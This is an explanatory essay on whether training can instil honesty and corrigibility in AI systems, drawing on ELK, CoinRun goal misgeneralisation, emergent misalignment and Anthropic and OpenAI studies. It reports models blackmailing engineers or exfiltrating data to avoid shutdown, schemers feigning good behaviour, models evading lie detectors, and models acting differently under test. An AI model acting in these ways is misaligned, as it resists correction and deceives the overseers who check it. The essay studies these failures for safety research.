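*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, studies a version of this choice in which the right concept is as plain as possible. In its example, an AI operates a vault to protect a diamond. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera will show after each one, and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and leave a picture of a diamond in front of the camera.

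To predict the footage correctly, the AI has to represent the tampering somewhere. The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases in which people know the answer. Two kinds of reporter do equally well on those cases:

- a direct translator, which converts what the AI represents about the diamond into an answer;
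- a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the footage.

When the camera shows a fake, the translator answers "no" and the simulator "yes". If people make no mistakes in the training data, both have the same loss, and which one training produces depends on the inductive bias. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way to answer, but they want a method that works even if it isn't.

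Labeling mistakes make the problem worse by favoring the simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get ten of them wrong. The simulator reproduces all ten errors, while the translator disagrees with the label each time. If the learner assigns each label a 1% chance of being wrong, each disagreement makes the simulator 99 times more likely relative to the translator. Ten disagreements give the simulator an advantage of 99¹⁰, or about 66 bits, which is more than three times the roughly 20 bits needed to name a concept from a list of a million.

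The translator can also be hard to specify. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the center's announcement of a contest on the problem, explains that the hardest cases are those in which the AI's picture of the world is very different from ours and more complex. Translating between the two may then take a long description, while simulating a person stays comparatively easy. Contestants suggested adding a reward that would favour translators, such as one for answers that depend closely on the AI's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a simulator that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories a person might believe, so that its answers vary as much as the reward requires without being any more truthful.

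People can easily say what it means for a diamond to be on a pedestal, so the difficulty doesn't come from an unnatural concept. A language model also has to predict what people write, and representing what they believe helps it do that. According to the pointer argument, honesty should therefore be easy to learn, but "say what a person would believe" should be about as easy.

### What the genome can specify

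Humans are the only known learners that often acquire some honesty. In the 2023 exchange, the questioner pointed out that genes are too short to encode anything very unnatural. Yudkowsky gives figures for this in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs with four possibilities each, or 6 billion bits (750 megabytes). If 90% of it is junk and a tenth of the rest wires the brain, the brain's wiring gets about 7.5 megabytes, or 60 million bits.

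So no genome could contain an arbitrary rule on 40 attributes, which takes 1.1 trillion bits. However, the limit of 60 million bits is more than 4,000 times the size of the 14,400-bit target that a million examples are enough to learn. The limit rules out extremely unnatural goals, but it doesn't show that honesty is natural enough to be learned in training.

The answer was that genes supply only rough stand-ins such as empathy, and Yudkowsky describes how simple such a stand-in could be. The brain already predicts other people by running in a special mode that simulates them. A very simple extra circuit could make a person feel some of what the simulated person feels, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on their foot. Specifying the circuit takes few bits because it uses existing machinery. He compares this to an animal that grows thicker fur in cold weather. The cold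 triggers the growth, but the animal's genes contain the instructions, and a different species might not respond at all. He expects gradient descent on a large network to produce something quite different from a human child, whatever the training data.

Alexander suggested a simpler explanation. Young children who steal cookies get caught nearly every time, even when they expect to get away with it. Their brains therefore learn "never steal" instead of "don't get caught stealing", and keep that rule later. An AI could learn the same way if its trainers caught nearly every violation while it was still bad at hiding them. Yudkowsky objected that experimental psychology has found built-in abilities in this very area, such as detecting cheats.

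People also disagree about whether genes could refer to learned concepts at all. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that the concept of death doesn't form in a predictable place in the brain, so genes can't attach fear to it directly. One critic replied that genes could store a few compressed examples and attach the fear to whichever neuron responds to them most strongly. That would be a pointer in the sense used above. In principle, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no examples could single out one of a million concepts.

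If genes can do neither, people must learn most of their values, which makes Alexander's explanation more plausible. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* takes this view and argues that the formation of human values "is not that complex". *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* sets out the related argument that an AI, like a person, will live among intelligent creatures who treat it better if they can understand and trust it. Similar pressures gave people niceness, fairness and honesty, so these may be easier to instil than the finer details of human values.

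The human example shows that a short recipe can produce some honesty in a brain like ours. But human honesty is a low standard for a system that might become far more powerful than its trainers. Alexander claims only that the ethics of "at least a few people" would survive absolute power.

### Accepting correction

Developers might not need to get honesty or human values right on the first attempt if the system let them fix their mistakes. A corrigible system lets people correct it, including by changing its goals or shutting it down. Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) regard corrigibility as anti-natural.

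*Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, which adopts Yudkowsky's framing of the problem, gives the main reason. Capable agents with very different goals tend to want some of the same things, such as survival and resources, and to protect their goals from change, as the AI that wanted paperclips did. "Let people correct you" is a short instruction, but it conflicts with what an agent would do to achieve almost any other long-term goal.

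Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the report about the vault, argues that imperfectly corrigible agents tend to become more corrigible. An agent that knows its overseer's preferences only roughly still knows that the overseer would want it to learn them better, so it helps with that. It also builds new agents to share the overseer's preferences rather than its own distorted copy. Developers could then get the same good result from any goal in a region around the exact one. If that region had 2⁴⁰ times the prior probability of the exact goal, hitting it would take 40 fewer bits.

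One objection is that a region of possible goals is an attractor only if it draws an agent back from every direction. Suppose an agent's goals can drift in a million independent directions, and each has a 99.999% chance of being safe. The chance that all are safe is about one in 22,000. A commenter replied that training probably moves a system in relatively few directions, and that with 100 directions the chance rises to 99.9%. Both figures depend on assumptions that nobody has tested.

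*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* points out that the "basin" is in practice a cycle in which engineers test a system, understand its problems and design fixes. An agent that doesn't accept correction has a reason to interfere with that cycle. The pull toward corrigibility is therefore only as strong as the engineers' ability to detect faults, and a system that was corrigible only when watched would pass their tests.

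Some proposals try to remove the conflict between corrigibility and other goals. Max Harms said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers should make corrigibility the only target, instead of adding it to a goal such as curing cancer. Harms accepts much of MIRI's case and considers the plan risky. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi also gives the agent a task but ranks it last, after deference to humans, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness and low impact. The weights are so far apart that no gain on a lower item can make up for a loss on a higher one. Nayebi proves that an agent with these goals behaves corrigibly in a formal game about an off switch.

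The proof shows that corrigibility can be consistent with doing useful work, and that an exact description of it can be fairly short. The proof assumes an agent that already has the right goals, so it doesn't show that gradient descent would produce one. MIRI's argument is strongest against systems that acquire some other long-term goal first, because they would have a reason to resist later training in corrigibility.

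### Are schemers' goals simpler?

Carlsmith's schemers, which perform well in training in order to gain power later, have the strongest reason to resist. Besides the counting argument, there is a simplicity argument that training could select the simplest of the many goals that could motivate scheming, whereas an honest system needs one particular kind of goal.

Carlsmith estimates how large this advantage could be. If "honesty" takes at most a million parameters and the simplest schemer's goal takes one, scheming saves at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of a trillion-parameter model. But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, because it has to understand what its trainers want in order to pretend. It can therefore save parameters only on the pointer to its goal. Suppose the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals. A 50-bit label can distinguish them all, so an average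 pointer needs no more than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, one twenty-billionth of the model. The schemer may also need extra parameters for reasoning about when to behave well and when to defect.

Whether 50 bits is small depends on why training favours simplicity. The explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing is that simple algorithms leave more parameters free for earning reward, in which case 50 parameters hardly matter. But small networks also seem to favour simple functions before training begins, with each extra bit roughly halving a function's probability. If the same were true of goals in a large model, a 50-bit advantage would make the simpler goal about 10¹⁵ times more likely. Training data would not reduce that advantage as long as the schemer behaved perfectly during training.

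Carlsmith points out that if simplicity alone determined which goals a system learns, and "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training should produce systems with that goal even if every task was about collecting gold coins. He doubts this, and so do most people who worry about schemers, since they usually imagine goals related to the training tasks. One explanation for this connection is that concepts which matter during training become easier to turn into goals. But a system trained to be honest uses the concept of honesty constantly, so the same effect would make honesty easier to adopt as a goal.

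## What trained systems learn when the data leave the goal open

An early experiment closely resembles Carlsmith's case of an AI that trains only on collecting gold coins. CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, of 10, for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, so an agent would earn the same reward whether its goal was to get the coin or to go right.

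Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which happens when a system in a new situation keeps its abilities but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded.

One test for separating a wrong goal from incompetence compared two explanations of an agent's path through a small grid. Either the agent was heading for a particular square, or it was following a rule without a goal. When an agent went to the square where the goal had been during training, the goal explanation made its path several million times more probable. When an agent had memorised a route and got stuck after starting somewhere else, the rule without a goal was about 14 times more probable. This test gives "goal"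 a testable meaning, but the calculation becomes impractical in anything much bigger than such a grid.

### How few moved coins it took

A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), measured the failure. An agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end got the coin in 59.13% of levels where it had been moved. A program that ignored the screen and switched at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%, by bumping into it. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the coin was visible behind the agent, but the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

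Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin moved in some of the levels. Moving it in just 2% of them (2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced the error, and moving it in more helped further. At 2%, an agent that always goes right would still collect about 99% of all the coins in training if it hit a moved coin by accident 59% of the time, so learning to seek the coin added very little reward.

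This is a problem for the counting argument. The rule "go to the coin in those 2,000 levels, and go right in all others" fits the training data perfectly, as do an enormous number of other rules that chase some coins and ignore the rest, yet the agents mostly learned to go to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an even clearer case, in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a training level. The agent then found coins anywhere in the level, although "look for a coin once you are near the end" would have worked just as well in training.

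The result supports the reply that data and inductive bias can pick out the intended goal, and it involves a goal rather than an ability like addition. But the experimenters knew that the coin's position was the problem, and they could move it. To do the same for honesty, the training data would need correctly labeled cases in which a lie would have gone unnoticed. The agents' sensitivity to a 1% difference in reward is also less reassuring when reviewers miss some deceptions and so reward them.

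### Which rival goal wins

Langosco and colleagues repeated the experiment with a game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the mouse learned to go to that corner. They then varied the training by letting the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the mouse did when tested with cheese anywhere in the maze, but it still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. Enough variation for one game can therefore be too little for another.

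In a second maze, the target in training was a yellow diagonal line. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding trials in which the red line blocked the way to it. The reward in training favoured neither colour nor shape, so the preference for colour came from the inductive bias.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, offers a possible way to predict these choices. It suggests that training produces the simplest goal that succeeds, because more settings of a network's weights should produce that goal than a more complex one. This is the volume hypothesis applied to goals, and the post's writers had not tested it. In one of their examples, an agent in a game collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters, and it keeps collecting shields after the last monster has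 gone. Both "collect shields and apples" and "collect shields while there are monsters" work while monsters are around, but the first is simpler.

Further training can replace a simple goal with a more complicated one. In another of the post's examples, an agent is rewarded for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. At first it chops any tree it finds, but it later learns to chop only when more than six are left. A commenter concluded that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how simple those things are, as it does with staircase functions.

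Simplicity also can't be the whole explanation, because two parts of the same CoinRun system learned different things from the same experience. The actor chooses the moves. The critic estimates how much reward is coming, and training uses its estimates to improve the actor. The critic gave high values to positions at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the actor had learned to value the wall too, it would have stopped there, but it had learned to go right and walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

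How often an agent gets feedback on a rival goal may also matter. In a third game, agents used keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When the proportions were reversed, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to pursue keys more easily because they came across keys more often than they earned rewards.

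These experiments trained small networks to play video games, and none of the networks could have known that it was in training. The experiments show that a perfect reward signal can leave the goal open, but they can't show how often this happens in a system that already has a concept of what its developers want.

### Bad medical advice

Language models do have such concepts when developers fine-tune them, or train them further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that a survey of experts before Betley and colleagues published their result showed it was highly unexpected.

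The training data fit at least two targets, a narrow one ("write insecure code") and a broad one ("be harmful"). A model tends to learn the broad one, though people would probably expect it to learn the narrow one, since the data are all about code. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo and Turner investigate why. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice instead of code, then asked it medical and general questions.

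| Training data or method | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| One part bad medical advice to 12 parts good advice on other subjects | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with a penalty for changing behaviour on other subjects | up to 65% | 0% |

Adding good advice on other subjects didn't stop the model from becoming broadly misaligned, even when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. With less bad advice than that, the model didn't properly learn either the narrow target or the broad one. The good advice directly contradicted the broad target and made up five-sixths of the data, whereas in CoinRun contradicting examples in 2% of the data were enough.

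Soligo and Turner got the narrow target only by changing the training objective. They ran the original model and the one being trained on non-medical examples and penalised any difference between their predictions. The resulting model gave bad medical advice as often as before but answered the general questions normally. So the model could represent the narrow target, and the difficulty was in getting training to produce it.

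They then compared the two solutions in three versions, which differed in how many numbers training could adjust. The smallest version trained a single list of numbers to add to the model's internal state, halfway through its 48 layers. The other two trained a small adapter and a larger one at the same place.

In one comparison, the researchers measured each solution's efficiency, meaning how low the loss on the medical data gets for a given size of change to the model. They scaled each finished solution's numbers up and down and measured the loss at each size. The general solution reached its best loss with a smaller change than the narrow one typically needed. It also had the lower loss when each solution was at its own best size.

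The other comparison was of stability. They replaced part of each solution x with random noise y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y.

If x and y are equally large, the total size stays the same. With ε = 0.6, for instance, 80% of the original solution remains, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. At every noise level and in all three versions, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one. When Soligo and Turner removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model drifted back to the general solution.

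### Why the broad target is easier

It is odd that being harmful in general should make a model better at the specific task of giving bad medical advice. One explanation from the discussion under the write-up is that the narrow solution needs a filter that recognises medical questions, and training punishes the filter's mistakes heavily. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose the narrow model gives the expected bad answer a probability of 0.9 when its filter works, but only 0.001 in the 5% of cases when the filter fails. Its average loss is

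0.95 × ln(1/0.9) + 0.05 × ln(1/0.001) ≈ 0.45.

A generally harmful model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22. The narrow model has twice that loss, even though it is better in 95% of cases.

Another commenter doubted that the filter would fail so often, because language models are very good at telling whether a question is medical. The way the data were made suggests a different explanation. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice in response to a short instruction asking for subtle misalignment, so a model may easily learn to behave as though it had been given that instruction. Limiting the behavior to medical questions is an extra condition, which takes extra bits to learn.

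A model that learns the easiest target that fits its data may therefore learn something its developers didn't intend. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that gradient descent finds whatever most easily improves behaviour, but it goes against the pure counting argument. Hardly any of the functions that give bad medical advice behave in a recognisably consistent way on other subjects, yet the model learned a tendency that people have a word for. Presumably it had formed that concept before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning only had to select it.

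By the same reasoning, unconditional honesty should be more efficient and stable than honesty with an exception for what the reviewer won't notice. This supports the optimists, but only where the labels are right. The argument doesn't count against the human simulator from the vault example, which needs no such exception.

With a weaker penalty, some of Soligo and Turner's models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions and appeared to have learned the narrow target. When the team scaled up the changes training had made to those models, misaligned answers appeared. The models had learned the general solution, but the penalty had kept its effect too small for the test to detect.

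### How solid the finding is

Two papers from 2026 support different conclusions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to see whether training could reach another solution. They found no strong run that fit the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They could also use the model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. Much of the outcome therefore depends on what the model was like before fine-tuning, which agrees with the view that the learner's prior decides what the data leave open.

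*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it much more brittle than earlier work suggested. The length of the responses in the training data accounted for most of an early result, in which a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. After the experimenters evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning the same, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. The paper also found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment leaves a stable mark inside a model.

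This makes it risky to assume that every model finds the same "general solution". The training and test tasks are also more alike in the advice experiments than in the insecure-code experiment, because medical questions and general ones are both requests for an answer in ordinary conversation. None of these experiments trained a model that had anything to gain by hiding what it had learned, so they provide little evidence about schemers.

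### The same data after different reading

We can study underdetermination more directly by keeping the examples fixed and changing the model's prior. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues that did this with two identical models. They first trained one model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie de Meaux, by pro-American values. They trained the other on documents that explained the same preferences by affordability. They then fine-tuned both models on the same statements of these preferences. Afterwards, the first model leaned towards pro-American positions on policy, and the second preferred accessible products in fields such as art and fashion.

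Bayes's rule gives the reason. For two explanations A and B,

odds of A over B after the data = odds before × P(data | A) / P(data | B).

If both explanations predict the same cheeses, the last fraction is 1, so the odds stay where the documents had already set them. More cheese data wouldn't change them.

Li and colleagues used the same method on a safety problem. They tested how models behave as agents that learn they will soon be shut down and can blackmail someone or copy data out to prevent it. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 54% to 7% for the openly available model Qwen3-32B, and from 68% to 5% for the older Qwen2.5-32B. A rival method from OpenAI reached 14% and 48%, respectively. The new method needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data for comparable results.

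The documents had to state that the behaviour followed from the values, not just mention both. Models that had learned only rules tended to reinterpret them, for instance by treating their own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that a rule was supposed to prevent.

These results give some support to the questioner of 2023, who asked why a suitable bias couldn't make up for what the data leave open. Here the developers supplied the bias as text. But Li's team did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, and they studied only one form of misalignment. A model that reads about a value and then acts on it in a test may still drop it under pressure that the test doesn't include.

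### Advice that changed the adviser

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran similar experiments on its own systems. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this, but concluded that the main cause was that nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the scenarios let the model act through tools such as email. In situations its safety training didn't cover, the model relied on what it had learned from text, including stories about AIs that misbehave. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

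The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios. The table shows the average rate of misaligned behaviour across three tests in which the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Amount, in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well and reasons about its values | about 29 million | about 3% |
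| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which a user has the dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 demonstrations of the right action, in situations very like the test, hardly helped. A model can fit those data by learning to ignore the opportunity without considering it, as many of the demonstrations did. Responses that also gave reasons for the choice ruled out more of the rival explanations. This is like giving the message filter the same labels with more information about why each example had its label.

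The advice data resemble the tests less than any other data in the table, since the AI has no tools and faces no dilemma of its own. Yet they worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size that was made to resemble the tests. Claude had rewritten every piece of advice to bring it closer to its constitution, a document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Without that step the rate was 19%, barely below its starting value, so the subject of the data alone doesn't explain the result.

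Results outside the tests matter more. Training on imitation dilemmas did not reduce misaligned behaviour in a separate, broader set of automated audits, while the small advice dataset produced the best overall score on an older version of those audits. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on imitation dilemmas, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. The CoinRun agent similarly did very well as long as the coin was in its usual place.

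Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, even though these texts didn't describe the blackmail test. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also targeted harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

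The results look lopsided compared with the medical experiment. A few thousand pieces of bad advice changed a model's behaviour on many subjects, while 10,000 good decisions changed little even on nearly the same subject. This may be because a model that already behaves well in most settings can fit more good behaviour with a small local adjustment, whereas harmful advice conflicts with how it answers in general. If so, whether a lesson spreads depends more on how much of the model has to change to fit it than on whether the lesson is good or bad. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

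Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a less encouraging view from inside the same company. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement covers more kinds of training than the Kutasov experiments, but Lindsey gives no failure rate. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct training generalised poorly. Together they count against both the hope that any reasonable set of good examples will teach a good goal and the claim that no data could.

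### Training against lies

Honesty training poses an extra problem because someone or something has to catch the lies. Experiments that train a model against an automatic lie detector have produced both honest models and models that evade the detector. Lying fell when the detector caught a large share of lies, when the model learned from answers collected beforehand instead of from its own new attempts, and when a strong penalty kept it close to its original behaviour.

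A little arithmetic shows why the detection rate can't be enough by itself. Suppose a lie gains 1 point if the detector misses it and costs c points if the detector catches it. If the detector catches a share q of all lies, a model that always lies gets an average of

(1 − q) − c × q

points per lie, which is negative once q exceeds 1/(1 + c). With c = 4, catching more than 20% of lies makes indiscriminate lying a bad policy. But a model that lies only when the detector will miss it gains a point every time, even if the detector catches 99% of lies overall. Only perfect detection removes that incentive. Short of that, developers depend on the model failing to find the exceptions, and learning from old answers and staying close to the original model both make them harder to find. A more capable model might find them anyway.

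This is the same choice as in CoinRun, between the intended goal and one that matches it wherever the reward is right. The results support the optimists where detection is good and the search is limited, but they also support the 2023 worry about crude detectors. They don't show whether detection would be good, or the search limited, for a system that understands its detector better than its developers do.

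### Tests and real use

Every result about language models in this section comes from tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares models' behaviour in tests and in real use. Some models that often reason about what a test is for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what one might expect. What a model thinks a test is measuring may explain part of the gap. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests helped show which model was safer, even though they gave inaccurate estimates of how often each would misbehave.

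That comparison requires situations that occur in both places. In real use, models encounter many warnings they can respect or ignore, but so far they have had few chances to gain lasting power, and those chances are what would distinguish a schemer from an honest system. Developers have often looked for clues in the reasoning that models write out before they answer. This is becoming less reliable because, according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.
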